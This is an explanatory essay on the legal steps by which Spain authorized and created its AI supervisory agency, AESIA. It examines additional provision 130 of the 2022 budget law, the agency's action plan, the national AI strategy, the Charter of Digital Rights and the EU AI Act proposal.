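# How Spain authorized its AI supervisory agency (AESIA), 2021–2022

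## What Spanish law requires to create a state agency

The Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA) is Spain's state agency for supervising artificial intelligence. It is based in A Coruña, in the north-west, and belongs to the ministry for digital transformation. Its main task is to enforce the AI Act, the EU regulation on AI that came into force in August 2024. A Spanish bill on AI governance, which went to committee in June 2026 according to the Congreso de los Diputados (2026), would define its share of that work. As the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) describes the bill, AESIA would be the main supervisor of AI systems that no product legislation covers, such as those in employment, biometrics and education, alongside the data protection agency (AEPD) and the judiciary's governing council. Creating AESIA took several legal acts because Spanish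 law divides the creation of a state agency between parliament and government. Parliament first authorized the government, in the budget law for 2022, to promote a law creating the agency. A law on start-up companies followed in December 2022, then a government decree in August 2023, and the agency could not start work until its governing council had met.

### The legal instruments

An ordinary law (*ley*) is an act that the Cortes Generales, the Spanish parliament, pass by simple majority. The yearly budget law is an ordinary law with special limits on its contents. The Constitutional Court developed these limits in its case law, and the legislature restated them in the preamble to the 2021 budget law, *Ley 11/2020, de 30 de diciembre, de Presupuestos Generales del Estado* (*Boletín Oficial del Estado* [BOE], the official gazette, 2020). A budget law must forecast revenue and authorize spending.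 It may include other provisions only if they relate directly to revenue, spending or general economic policy, and are a necessary complement for carrying out the budget and that policy. Such provisions may stay in force after the budget year ends.

Such clauses usually come near the end of the law. An additional provision (*disposición adicional*) is a numbered clause after the main articles, often on a separate matter. A final provision (*disposición final*) comes after the additional provisions and often amends other laws.

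A royal decree (*real decreto*) is a regulation that the government approves in the Council of Ministers, the Spanish cabinet. It ranks below a law. A royal decree-law (*real decreto-ley*), which the government issues in urgent cases, has the force of law at once, but the Congress must vote on it within thirty days. "Statute" here always means the *estatuto*, the internal constitution of a public body, which the government approves by royal decree.

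### From draft bill to working agency

Under Article 91 of Ley 40/2015, Spain's public sector law, only a law can create a state public body (consolidated text, BOE 2015). The law creating the body must state its type, its general aims and the ministry responsible for it. It must also set out the body's resources and any special rules on staff, contracts, property or tax that need the rank of law.

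Most of the work happens before the bill reaches parliament. The draft goes to the Council of Ministers with a proposed statute, an initial action plan and a finance ministry report on whether the proposal meets the requirements of Article 91. The report must be favourable, so in practice the finance ministry can stop a new body at this stage.

Article 92 governs the action plan, which must contain at least:

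- the reasons for a new body, including why no existing one can do the work and why the two would not duplicate each other;
- the proposed legal form, with an analysis of why it is more efficient than the alternatives;
- the internal structure and the staff it needs;
- a draft budget for the first year and a study of whether the body can pay its way later;
- objectives, indicators to measure them, and the consequences of missing them.

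After the body is created, its parent ministry uses the plan to check its performance, and the body must add a yearly plan to it. If the yearly plan is late through the body's own fault, its transfers from the state budget stop until it submits the plan, unless the Council of Ministers decides otherwise. A body that fails to meet the aims that justified its creation can be dissolved.

AESIA's public plan, the *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024), covers the first point on the list only thinly. Its opening chapter bases the need for an agency largely on the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which would have required each member state to "select" a national supervisory authority. A few paragraphs later, the plan describes this as a duty to "create" one. The difference matters for Article 92 because a state can select a body that it already has.

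The next step is the statute, which under Article 93 must cover the body's functions and powers, its organs, its assets and funding, and its rules on staff, budget and contracts. The finance ministry and the parent ministry propose it jointly, and the Council of Ministers must approve and publish it before the body starts to operate. AESIA's statute was BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023).

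An agency does not start operating when its statute is published. That decree tied AESIA's effective start to the first meeting of its governing council (*Consejo Rector*). The council had to meet within three months of the decree's entry into force and appoint the director at that meeting. A new body must also register in the national inventory of public-sector entities, and the tax authority will not give it a definitive tax number without the certificate of registration.

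### How the state agency came back

A few years earlier, these steps could not have created a state agency, because the law did not allow new ones. Parliament had introduced this type of body in 2006. According to the preamble of that law, in BOE (2006), the central government would normally create state agencies, and the older types of public body would survive as exceptions. Ley 40/2015 repealed the 2006 law with effect from October 2016 and left state agencies off its list of public bodies. Existing agencies, such as the air safety agency, whose statute dates from 2008, continued to operate. But the central government could not create new ones, because Article 84 of Ley 40/2015 forbids it to create any type of entity that is not on the list.

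Final provision 34 of the 2021 budget law, Ley 11/2020 of 30 December 2020, put state agencies back on the list. The government confirmed this in the preamble of BOE's *Real Decreto 466/2026, de 10 de junio* (2026), which adapts older bodies to the 2015 law. An editorial note in BOE's *Ley 40/2015, de 1 de octubre, de Régimen Jurídico del Sector Público* (2015) traces the new section on agencies, which begins at Article 108 bis, to paragraph 8 of final provision 34. A year after Ley 11/2020, another budget law authorized an agency for AI.

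Under Article 108 bis, a state agency has its own legal personality, assets and management autonomy, can exercise public powers, and exists to carry out government programmes. It operates under a multi-year management contract that sets its objectives, staff ceilings, resources and the consequences of failure. The governing council proposes this contract within three months of its first meeting, and three ministries jointly approve it. The agency may not borrow unless a law allows it, except for short-term credit of up to 5 percent of its budget.

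The same article requires the name of every state agency to include the words "Agencia Estatal". AESIA's decree uses "Agencia Española" instead, though the cover of the agency's action plan uses "Agencia Estatal".

### The choice among four forms

Article 92 requires a comparison of legal forms, and AESIA provides one in Annex I of its plan, under a heading about the alternatives considered before the agency was created. The public version is a revision from August 2024, a year after the decree. The annex compares the state agency with three other options. One is a public business entity (*entidad pública empresarial*), a public body that provides services or goods for payment and works mostly under private law. Another is a state company (*sociedad mercantil estatal*), a commercial company that the state controls, usually through a majority of the shares.

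The remaining option was to keep the work inside the ministry, without creating a new body, under the looser management rules of BOE's *Real Decreto-ley 36/2020, de 30 de diciembre* (2020). The government issued that decree-law to modernize the administration and carry out the Recovery, Transformation and Resilience Plan, Spain's programme for spending EU pandemic-recovery money. BOE (2020) published it on the same day as the 2021 budget law, which provided another of the four options.

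| | State agency | Public business entity | Flexible management in a ministry | State company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Law, action plan, statute by royal decree | Law, statute by royal decree | No new body | Decision of the Council of Ministers |
| Public powers | Yes, except expropriation and regulation | Only for organs that the statute names | Yes | Only if a law grants them |
| Budget | Binding total, with most items inside it adjustable | Estimates; mostly market income | Binding by service and programme | Estimates; mostly market income |
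| Uncommitted money at year's end | Can go into next year's budget | Not applicable | Lapses | Not applicable |
| Staff | Contract staff within the yearly hiring limit; top managers on special contracts; own list of posts | Mostly under labour law | Priority in reassigning staff; temporary appointments | Under labour law |
| Internal control | No prior check of each expense; continuous financial control and audit | Same as the agency | Reduced prior check | Same as the agency |
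| External control | Court of Auditors | Court of Auditors | Court of Auditors | Court of Auditors |

From this, AESIA concludes that an agency has more autonomy and flexibility than the other forms. The written reasons after the table are mostly about money and digital services. Spain's administration faced an unprecedented change in its digital culture, which would require many technology projects. Ordinary ministry rules on staff, contracts and budgets were not fully compatible with the speed the projects needed. An agency could manage the "extraordinary volume" of recovery funds within the EU's tight deadlines, which AESIA calls one of the main reasons for the new model. The annex then lists seven benefits, including reuse of assets, a common technological model, more specialized staff, and control of the recovery plan.

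These reasons hardly mention supervision of AI. Apart from the agency's own name, the word "supervision" occurs once, referring to oversight of projects under the national AI strategy. Elsewhere in the plan, AESIA links the agency form to its supervisory functions, but only in a general remark about administrative agility.

Speed is also a fairly weak argument for creating an agency. According to the annex's table, the looser contracting rules of the 2020 decree-law were available to all four forms, so they gave an agency no advantage over a ministry department. An agency did have other advantages. Its expenses did not each need a prior check, it could keep uncommitted money, and its director could move most funds without asking the finance minister. But an agency takes time to create. The looser rules were available from the end of 2020, while the decree creating AESIA dates from August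 2023, so this was a slow way to start spending recovery money. AESIA's staffing plan, which had 23 posts for 2023 at a cost of about €598,000, also suggests that the agency was not designed to handle large sums.

Someone probably adapted the annex from another file. In the definition of a state company, the table includes a remark that one of the legal cases "does not apply to the SGAD". The SGAD is the Secretaría General de Administración Digital, the secretariat that then ran the government's own digital services, and the remark makes little sense unless the SGAD was the body that needed a legal form. The SGAD also appears in a list of the ministry's spending units, but it would be there in any case. The benefits fit a body that runs digital services far better than a supervisor, and the budget rules in the table come from the 2021 budget law, which suggests an early draft. Spain later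 set up a state agency for digital administration, and BOE (2024) published its statute in November 2024.

This is an inference from the text, and no official account confirms it. There could also be an innocent explanation, since both files would have come from the same ministry and a comparison of legal forms changes little from one body to another. Still, if the inference is right, the written reasons are weak evidence of why an AI supervisor in particular had to be a state agency.

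The table and the law behind it provide a better case for the agency form. AESIA has to inspect and impose penalties. Under Article 113 of Ley 40/2015, a state company cannot hold public authority unless a law exceptionally grants it administrative powers, and a public business entity must normally fund itself from market income, which a supervisor does not have. These requirements rule out both options without relying on the argument about recovery funds. A ministry department is harder to rule out because it already has public powers. The case against it depends on how much autonomy a supervisor needs.

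The published table in the annex notably has no column for the independent administrative authority (*autoridad administrativa independiente*). Article 109 of Ley 40/2015 provides this form for bodies that regulate or supervise an economic sector or activity and need independence from the government to do so. The AEPD is one. Officials may have considered this form at an earlier stage. Choosing a state agency was still lawful, because Article 88 lists the supervision of economic sectors among the tasks of ordinary public bodies, and an independent authority would have needed a law establishing that the job required independence.

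But the chosen form keeps the supervisor close to the government. AESIA lists independence among its principles and bases it on the training and professionalism of its staff, which concerns the employees more than who directs them. The agency's president is the Secretary of State who runs SEDIA, the ministry's department for AI policy. Carme Artigas held both posts when the ministry announced the first governing council, which also had four seats for ministry representatives (ESMARTCITY, 2023). María González Veracruz, Secretary of State since September 2024, is named in both posts in an agreement published in June 2025 (BOE, 2025).

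## Making the case: the AI strategy, the Charter of Digital Rights and the EU proposal

SEDIA, whose head presides over AESIA, produced most of the Spanish policy papers that preceded the agency. It wrote the national AI strategy, ENIA, and set up the group that drafted the Charter of Digital Rights. Neither document provided for a supervisory agency. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act called for each country to have an AI supervisor, and let each decide whether to create a new body or use an existing one.

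SEDIA dates from January 2020, when Pedro Sánchez formed his coalition government. It replaced an earlier secretariat of state for digital policy and was part of the enlarged ministry for economic affairs. It was the first department of its rank in Spain with AI in its name. Its first head was Carme Artigas, who had founded a big-data company. SEDIA's job in AI policy was mainly to promote the technology, and its creation did not commit Spain to any form of AI supervision. ENIA later made SEDIA the coordinator of efforts to bring AI into the economy.

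### The national strategy

The government presented its national AI strategy, the *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (ENIA), on 2 December 2020, according to a page on the state's open-data portal (datos.gob.es, 2020). The strategy covers 2020 to 2025 and groups 30 measures under six axes (Gobierno de España, 2020).

| Axis | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research and innovation | 7 | Network of excellence in AI; research "missions" on large social problems |
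| 2. Skills and talent | 4 | National digital skills plan; programme to attract foreign researchers |
| 3. Data and infrastructure | 5 | Data office; language technology plan; supercomputing |
| 4. AI in business | 4 | Grants to companies; NextTech venture capital fund |
| 5. AI in public administration | 5 | Innovation laboratory (GobTechLab); AI training for officials |
| 6. Ethics and regulation | 5 | Quality seal; Charter of Digital Rights; Advisory Council |

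The government planned to invest €600 million between 2021 and 2023, in addition to the NextTech fund, and hoped to attract about €3.3 billion of private investment. Much of the early money went to research and industry. In *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial. Desarrollo y regulación*, Valle del Olmo (2022), SEDIA's deputy director for AI, reviewed the strategy's first year and a half. He listed €105 million in grants for AI close to the market, €50 million for research missions and €22 million for a quantum computer. For the sixth axis, he reported meetings of the Advisory Council and the approval of the Charter but gave no amounts.

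The sixth axis is nonetheless where a supervisor would belong. Its aim was to find out whether Spain's existing ethical and legal rules were enough for AI, and to adjust them if not. The government divided the work into a legal part (protecting recognized rights and finding gaps in the law), a technical part (standards and methods for automated services) and an ethical part. It also accepted that certifying a system once would not be enough, because proper supervision means following the system afterwards. The five measures were:

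- a national quality seal for AI, with a catalogue of measures to supplement European certification;
- observatories to assess the ethics, legality and social impact of algorithms in public administration;
- the Charter of Digital Rights;
- a national model for governing the ethics of AI, run through the AI Advisory Council;
- forums for public debate, in Spain and abroad.

None of these measures, nor any of the other 25, created a supervisory body. The observatories and a planned register of automated systems, which was to include an ethical and legal evaluation of each system, come fairly close, but both concerned systems used by the administration itself. For private companies, the strategy relied on certification, the seal and future European law.

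The Advisory Council also covered the private sector, but only as an adviser. A ministerial order of July 2020 had created it as a consultative body of experts. Under the strategy, it would evaluate the effects of AI on industry, the administration and society, comment on new versions of ENIA, and advise on training and open data. The strategy did not give it the job of inspecting or fining companies.

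AESIA's action plan describes this part of ENIA as an advisory mechanism for analysing and verifying the safe development of AI, together with an ethical and regulatory framework. The description is accurate about the advice and the framework, but "verifying" overstates the council's role, since it was to study the effects of AI in general and had no means of checking a particular company's system. Sánchez was more modest in his foreword to the strategy, where he promised mechanisms for "observing" the ethics of AI.

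The government had good reason not to propose a supervisor in 2020, because it would have had little to enforce. The Commission had published a white paper on AI that February but no draft law, and the strategy committed Spain only to taking an active part in the European talks. The government also planned to publish new versions of ENIA within two years, so an agency could be added later, but AESIA was not one of the strategy's measures.

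### Component 16 and the recovery money

The strategy gained a stronger status in 2021, when it became part of the Recovery Plan. ENIA is Reform 1 of Component 16, one of the plan's thirty components (BOE, 2024). Most of the strategy's funding came through this component. Others also contributed, including Component 11 on modernizing the administration and Component 19 on digital skills (Gobierno de España, 2023).

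Under the EU's recovery rules, a country receives its money in instalments as it meets milestones and targets. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, approves these for each country. The Council's *Annex to the Council Implementing Decision on the approval of the assessment* (2021) lists Spain's reforms and investments. If the plan had required Spain to create an AI agency, the annex would have included the agency as a milestone with a date, and a payment might have depended on it.

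AESIA maintains that its creation fulfilled what the Recovery Plan provided for. In support, it cites Component 16, which covers leadership in Spanish-language AI, skilled jobs, productivity, wider use of AI in companies (especially small and medium-sized ones), data repositories, and public and private investment in AI innovation. It also cites ENIA's advisory mechanism and ethical framework. It mentions no milestone for an agency, although one would have been its best argument. This suggests that no such milestone existed, but AESIA's report is imprecise elsewhere, so the omission doesn't prove it.

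The government presented the final plan on 21 April 2021, the same day the Commission published its proposal for the AI Act. Officials therefore wrote Component 16 before there was a formal EU proposal to require a national AI supervisor.

AESIA also argues that the plan's digital goals required a more autonomous form of public body, but this argument would apply equally to other state agencies, such as one for meteorology.

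### The Charter of Digital Rights

The Charter, ENIA's third measure on ethics, was ready in July 2021. SEDIA had begun with a public consultation before any text was drafted. According to *Carta de Derechos digitales* (2024), a network of public law researchers submitted a paper at that stage, in July 2020, and commented on a first draft in September. The government then put a draft, *Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2020), out for public consultation in November. SEDIA also asked Spain's bioethics committee, the Comité de Bioética de España, for its opinion.

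An expert group led by Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo, a former justice minister, drafted the Charter. Gobierno de España's *Carta Derechos Digitales* (2021) lists five rapporteurs, twelve other experts, and representatives of two ministries and the AEPD. According to a footnote, the members did not agree on every point. At least one change made the text more cautious. The November draft stated that the fundamental rights in the Constitution and in human rights treaties "are guaranteed" in the digital environment, which the final version changed to "are applicable".

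Article XXV, on AI, has three paragraphs. The first requires AI to centre on the person, pursue the common good and do no harm. The second covers the whole life of a system. It includes a right not to be discriminated against through decisions, data or processes based on AI, and calls for transparency, auditability, explainability, traceability and human oversight. The third gives people a right to ask for human intervention and to challenge automated decisions that affect them personally or financially.

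The article on public administration is more specific. Citizens should be able to learn which data an AI tool used in a procedure, its margin of error, and whether it made the decision or only informed it. Officials must explain their decisions in plain language, including when they depart from the system's proposal. People must make decisions that involve discretion unless a law allows otherwise, and algorithms for automated decisions need an impact assessment at the design stage.

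The Charter uses the language of rights and duties, but nobody can rely on it alone in court. Parliament did not pass it, and the government described it as having no normative character. It is meant to describe how existing rights apply to digital technology and to suggest principles for later laws and policies, not to create new fundamental rights. The enforceable rights it mentions, such as those over personal data, get their force from the laws it cites.

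The Charter comes closest to a commitment in its last article, where the government undertakes to adopt suitable measures, within its powers, to make the Charter effective. An agency could be one such measure. A right to auditable AI means little if nobody has the power to audit, which is a reasonable argument for giving some body that power, though not necessarily a new one. For protection, the Charter refers people to the administrative and judicial remedies in existing law. It refers to the data protection authority for data protection but names no authority for AI.

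AESIA's plan makes little use of the Charter. It mentions the Charter after the main case for the agency, in a passage on the risks of AI that emphasizes the rights connected with safety and health. The passage then lists inaccurate results, bias that leads to discrimination, and the manipulation or polarization of opinion. It does not cite Article XXV, although that article covers discrimination directly. The plan uses the Charter as evidence that important rights are at stake and bases the legal argument for an agency on the EU proposal.

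### What the Commission's proposal required

The proposal for the AI Act sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, set requirements for high-risk systems, imposed transparency duties on some others and placed no new obligations on the rest. Article 59 set out how each country was to enforce these rules.

Under the EU proposal, each member state would "establish or designate" national competent authorities and designate one of them as its national supervisory authority. By default, the supervisory authority would also be the notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and the market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on sale or in use. A state could split these roles between several authorities for organizational or administrative reasons if it explained those reasons to the Commission. The supervisory authority would also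 be the Commission's single point of contact and represent the country on a new European AI board.

The EU proposal did not require Spain to create an agency, since a country could "designate" an existing authority. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission expected supervision to build on existing arrangements where possible, and estimated that a country would need between 1 and 25 full-time posts, depending on what was already in place. AESIA's initial 23 posts fall within that range, as would a new unit in an existing authority such as the AEPD.

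The proposal required an authority to have adequate money, enough permanent staff who understood AI, data, fundamental rights and product safety, and an organization that protected its objectivity and impartiality. Either a new specialist body or an existing one with more staff could meet these conditions. Article 59 did not require the same independence from the government that EU law requires of data protection authorities, so a state agency under SEDIA was compatible with the 2021 text.

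A new agency would not have supervised every AI system under the EU proposal. Under Article 63, financial supervisors would check AI systems used by banks, and existing product authorities would check AI in products such as machinery. For police, migration and asylum uses, each state would have to choose either its data protection authority or the body that already supervised those services.

In 2021 the EU proposal was still a draft and not binding. The European Parliament and the Council could change its articles on national authorities before adopting it.

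### Why Spain moved early

AESIA's official explanation is that creating the agency meant "anticipating and preparing" for duties that the regulation would impose. The proposal's chapters on authorities were to apply only three months after the regulation came into force, well before most of the other rules. Spain could not have created a state agency in three months, since about twenty months passed between the authorization and the statute. If it wanted a new body in time, it had to start before the EU had finished. But an existing body would have needed much less time, so the deadline justifies starting early only if Spain had already decided to create a new agency.

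Spanish officials also valued being early for its own sake. In the strategy, the government wrote of "sovereign and avant-garde" control over the AI revolution, and Sánchez wanted Spain to be a leading voice in Europe on technology. Valle del Olmo called the Charter's importance abroad "superlative" because it was the first of its kind in any member state. The government later emphasized that it was also the first to have an agency.

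The regulatory sandbox was part of the same effort. A sandbox is a trial in which companies test their products, or the rules themselves, under an authority's supervision. ENIA had briefly mentioned sandboxes as a way of promoting AI through regulation, and the Charter supported them for new business models. The Commission's proposal provided for them but did not require member states to set one up. Spain offered to host the first for the AI Act, and in June 2022 the government and the Commission presented the pilot in Brussels. Companies would try out the draft requirements for high-risk systems, and their experience would inform guidelines for others. The budget of about €4.3 million came from the recovery funds that financed ENIA.

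The sandbox gave Spain influence and practical knowledge, but it is weak evidence that Spain needed an agency. Parliament had authorized the agency six months before the Brussels presentation. The government issued the decree for the trial in November 2023, more than a year after testing was due to start, and put SEDIA in charge. A ministry department could evidently run this part of the work.

Valle del Olmo, the deputy director for AI in the department that wrote ENIA, wrote his article in May 2022, five months after the authorization. He reviewed what SEDIA had done under the strategy and what it planned for 2022 and 2023. He also covered the negotiations on the AI Act and described the proposal's risk categories in some detail, but mentioned neither the agency nor the sandbox. His subject was the strategy, and an official may have reasons not to discuss unfinished plans. Still, he apparently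 did not count the agency among the strategy's results, which is hard to reconcile with AESIA's later account that the agency followed naturally from ENIA.

Spain had another reason to move quickly because it was due to hold the rotating presidency of the Council in the second half of 2023, when it would chair the member states' negotiations and speak for them in talks with the European Parliament. A country with an agency and a trial under way would have more authority in that role, although the presidency required neither. Spain held the presidency when negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, with Artigas leading for the Council. The final law replaced the requirement for a single national supervisory authority with a requirement for at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority, with one market surveillance authority serving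 as the point of contact. These authorities had to exercise their powers independently. Member states could still designate existing bodies.

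## Writing the authorization into the 2022 budget law

Parliament put the authorization for AESIA in the 130th and last additional provision of the 2022 budget law. Congress held its final vote on the law on 28 December 2021, when the Commission's proposal for the AI Act was eight months old and still under negotiation.

### The text of additional provision 130

The provision, in BOE's *Ley 22/2021, de 28 de diciembre, de Presupuestos Generales del Estado* (2021), has a heading and four short paragraphs. The heading uses the word "creation" for AESIA, but the paragraphs do not create the agency.

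Paragraph 1 authorizes the government to "promote a law" (*impulsar una Ley*) under Article 91 to create AESIA. The agency would be a state agency with public legal personality, its own assets, management autonomy and administrative powers. Most of this repeats the general definition of a state agency. Parliament did not specify any powers, such as inspecting or fining companies. Under Article 25 of Ley 40/2015, an administration can impose penalties only if a law expressly gives it that power, so a later law would have to give it to AESIA.

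Paragraph 2 gives the agency the purpose of minimizing significant risks to people's safety, health and fundamental rights from the use of AI systems. The Commission's proposal names the same three interests, so whoever drafted the clause probably consulted it. The agency could act alone, work with other authorities or support private entities. Parliament did not define an AI system or a significant risk. It also did not limit the agency to systems used by the administration, a limit ENIA had placed on its planned observatories.

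The same paragraph provides for "full organic and functional independence" from public administrations. Organic independence usually means that a body is outside another body's hierarchy, and functional independence that it takes no instructions about its work. But paragraph 4 places the agency under SEDIA, in the economic affairs ministry. The two provisions could be compatible if the link to SEDIA is only administrative and the independence covers decisions in individual cases. That reading is generous, because the clause contains no safeguard, such as a fixed term for the director or a ban on instructions.

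Paragraph 3 makes the agency responsible for the "development, supervision and monitoring" of projects under ENIA and projects promoted by the EU, particularly those on AI regulation. This is an odd role for a supervisor, because the agency would help develop projects and then supervise them, and its parent department, SEDIA, coordinated ENIA. The reference to AI regulation is the closest the clause comes to mentioning the AI Act, and Parliament did not state that AESIA would enforce the Act.

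### Stronger wording for other bodies

In the same law, Parliament provided for two other new bodies in stronger terms. Additional provision 116 creates a university training centre for the national police. Additional provision 117 authorizes the creation of a state agency for digital administration, to digitalize public services and coordinate the government's IT units.

| | Police training centre (116) | Digital administration agency (117) | AESIA (130) |
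|---|---|---|---|
| Operative words | The centre "is created" | Its creation "is authorized" | The government may "promote a law" |
| Parent department | Interior ministry, through the police directorate | SEDIA | SEDIA |
| Resources listed | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline | Six months for its statutes | None | None |
| Next legal step | Statutes | Statute | Another law |

The clause on the police centre runs to thirteen paragraphs and covers its governing bodies, income, contracts and staff. The clauses on the two agencies are much shorter. Both give aims, tasks and a parent department, but neither lists the resources that Article 91 requires. They differ mainly in their operative words. The government could go straight to drafting a statute for the digital agency, but it had to return to parliament for AESIA.

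The two agency clauses also share almost the same sentences on SEDIA and the applicable law. Whoever drafted the AESIA clause had probably seen the one on the digital agency, so the weaker wording looks deliberate. The clause gives no reason for it, but one plausible reason is that AESIA's powers depended on an EU regulation that was still changing, so the details could wait. Constitutional caution is less likely, because parliament showed little of it when providing for the other two bodies.

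The direct route did not turn out to be faster, since the digital agency got its statute more than a year after AESIA did.

### What the authorization added

Article 87 of the Constitution allows the government to propose laws on its own initiative, so it could have sent Congress a bill creating AESIA even without provision 130. The provision also did not delegate to the government the power to issue rules with the force of law. Under Article 82, any such delegation by parliament must be express, cover a specific matter and set a time limit.

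The clause added almost nothing in strictly legal terms. It set no deadline, did not oblige the government to act, and could not bind parliament, which could reject the promised bill or create a different agency.

The clause's value was mostly political. A parliamentary majority had endorsed an AI agency and indicated its name, form, purpose and parent department, so a later change to any of these would need some explanation. Officials could also cite the clause. The Council of Ministers began choosing a seat for the agency in September 2022, before any law had created it. The agreement that started this process, BOE's *Acuerdo por el que se inicia el procedimiento para la determinación* (2022), opens with a reference to Ley 22/2021. The 2023 decree approving the agency's statute also starts from provision 130 and correctly describes it as an authorization to promote a law.

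### How the clause entered the law

The government presented its bill on 13 October 2021, and Congress published it two days later, according to Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley de Presupuestos Generales del Estado para el año 2022* (2021). The bill's preamble mentions the digital administration agency but no agency for AI. This suggests the AI clause was added later, though a preamble need not mention every provision.

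On 4 November Congress rejected the amendments that opposed the bill as a whole and sent it to committee. The amendments to the text, which Congress published on 11 November, are numbered 8 to 5288 and fill fifteen volumes.

The plenary debate began on 22 November. According to the Congreso de los Diputados record, the vice-president announced two days later that Congress had approved eleven compromise amendments to the additional, transitional, repealing and final provisions. A compromise amendment (*enmienda transaccional*) is a text that parties negotiate to replace an earlier proposal. The AESIA clause may have been among the eleven, but the vice-president identified them only by number, and the committee could also have added the clause earlier.

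The Senate made only one amendment, to the culture ministry's budget, in support of the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages (Congreso de los Diputados' *Enmiendas del Senado mediante mensaje motivado*, 2021). The AESIA clause must therefore have been in the text that Congress sent to the Senate at the end of November.

The layout of the law offers two more clues. Provision 130 comes at the end of a run of clauses that look like the results of negotiations with particular parties, including a review of train services between Bilbao and Karrantza, two waterworks in the Basque Country and vegetarian food in public canteens. Paragraph numbering also changes, from words ("Uno", "Dos") in provisions 113 to 121 to figures from 122 onwards. The AESIA clause uses figures and the one on the digital agency uses words, so different people may have drafted them, or the same people at different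 times.

Together, these signs make it likely that Congress added the clause, but they do not show who proposed it. One candidate is Más País–Verdes Equo, a small left-wing green party that sought changes to the budget. The provision just before AESIA's, on vegetarian food, would suit a green party, but that is very weak evidence of who proposed the AESIA clause. It is also unclear what justification the proposers gave.

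### The five million euros

Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted 2022 Budget Law including funding for the Spanish Agency*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, puts the funding for establishing AESIA at €5 million. Provision 130 mentions no money, and the entry gives no budget line. It also wrongly says that the government creates the agency by decree, leaving out the law that parliament required first. The figure may well be right, but it needs better support.

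The missing budget line would determine who could spend the money and on what. In provision 97, for example, parliament granted Madrid's transport consortium €126.9 million under the code 17.39.441M.454, which identifies the ministry, the service within it, the spending programme and the type of expense. A comparable code for AESIA would show whether the €5 million belonged to SEDIA or was a transfer reserved for the future agency.

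It is also unclear when the €5 million entered the budget. SEDIA's ministry was section 27, and when the plenary finished voting on amendments up to that section, the list of those approved included none for section 27. If Congress added the money to that ministry's budget, it probably did so in committee. Otherwise, the money may have been in the government's bill from the start.

An approved amendment did not always secure funding. In a correction of 4 December, Senado's *Proyecto de Ley de Presupuestos Generales del Estado para el año 2022* (2021) noted that the budget figures left out amendment 4421 because the budget line meant to fund it did not exist. Nothing connects that amendment with AESIA, but it shows why a reported sum is weaker evidence than a line in the final budget.

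A budget credit permits spending up to a certain amount for a certain purpose, but it does not create the body that will spend the money. AESIA did not exist in 2022, so it could not receive a transfer, hire staff or sign a contract. If the credit belonged to SEDIA, the ministry could have used it for preparatory work within the credit's purpose, such as studies or computer systems. If it was a transfer to the agency, the ministry would have had to wait or change the budget. Under the general budget law, Ley 47/2003, unspent credits normally lapse at the end of the year, so money for 2022 would not automatically have remained available for an agency that got its statute in August 2023.

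The sum was fairly large for a body of this size. It was more than eight times the staff costs AESIA later planned for 2023, though a new agency also has to pay for premises and equipment.

### Whether the clause belonged in a budget law

In *Nuevas garantías institucionales frente al avance de la transformación digital* (2022), José Luis Domínguez Álvarez, a doctoral researcher in administrative law at the University of Salamanca, criticized the clause. He welcomed the move towards AI governance but argued that a budget law was the wrong place for this authorization, which he called "perverse and incomprehensible".

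Domínguez Álvarez's argument depends on Article 134 of the Constitution, which gives Parliament less freedom with a budget than with other bills. Only the government can draft a budget, for instance, and amendments that raise spending or lower revenue need its consent. If a budget law could cover any subject, a government could use these restrictions to pass unrelated measures with little debate. People affected by a rule would also have trouble finding it. The Constitutional Court gave both reasons for limiting the content of budget laws in ruling 76/1992, the earliest of the eleven rulings he cites.

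The Court calls the revenue forecast and the spending authorization the "necessary" content of a budget law, and anything else "eventual" content. Eventual content must relate directly to the budget or economic policy, and it must also be necessary for interpreting them or carrying them out. Domínguez Álvarez joins these conditions with "or", so that meeting any one of them would seem to be enough. He still concludes that the clause fails, but he does not explain why it fails each condition.

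The best defence on the first condition is that, if parliament approved the €5 million for an agency, a clause describing that agency relates directly to spending. But the clause does not refer to the credit, and an eventual cost is not enough, since almost every new public body costs something. There is also a case based on economic policy, because ENIA was part of the Recovery Plan, the budget contained recovery funds, and paragraph 3 of the clause would have AESIA work on ENIA projects. This argument is reasonable for paragraph 3 but weaker for paragraph 2, whose aim is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

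The second condition is harder to meet. The authorization was not necessary to carry out the budget, because the government could already propose the law. A defender could argue that the clause explained what the €5 million was for, but a description in the budget line could have done that. If the clause did little, it caused little harm, but it is also harder to call it a necessary complement.

Domínguez Álvarez is probably right that the clause fails the stricter test, but the consequences were small. Parliament still had to pass another law before the agency could exist, so the clause did not deprive members of that debate. His objection is stronger for the police training centre and the digital agency, for which parliament required no second law. He presents the "promote a law" formula as used for both agencies, but the clause on the digital agency does not contain it.

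The preamble to the budget law provides little evidence that the AESIA clause respects the Court's doctrine. It states that the law contains only provisions that do, but the same sentence already appears in the October bill, Ministerio de Hacienda's *Proyecto de Ley de Presupuestos Generales del Estado para el año 2022*. If Congress added the clause later, the government wrote that sentence before the clause was in the bill.

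The prime minister, the ombudsman, fifty deputies or fifty senators could have asked the Constitutional Court to annul the clause, normally within three months of publication. Domínguez Álvarez mentions no such challenge in his criticism, published in June 2022 after that period had ended. The government was still citing the clause in 2023, though neither fact rules a challenge out. An ordinary court can refer a law to the Constitutional Court later, but only if its decision in a case depends on that law, and it is hard to imagine a case that depended on permission to propose a bill.

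### A new agency or a stronger AEPD

The other criticism concerns the choice of a new body. Domínguez Álvarez could not see why parliament had not strengthened the AEPD instead. He argued that the AEPD had extensive experience and had taken on protecting people's rights from algorithmic systems despite its limited resources, especially staff.

The case for the AEPD was stronger than this short passage suggests. Many of the AI systems that can harm people's rights process personal data, so the AEPD would have to deal with them whatever parliament decided. Adding a second supervisor might make companies answer to two authorities about the same system. The AEPD was also already independent of the government, as provision 130 promised AESIA would be. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which includes the AEPD, and the European Data Protection Supervisor had jointly recommended that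 data protection authorities become the national supervisors under the AI Act. Both bodies had an institutional interest in that outcome, but the Commission's proposal allowed it.

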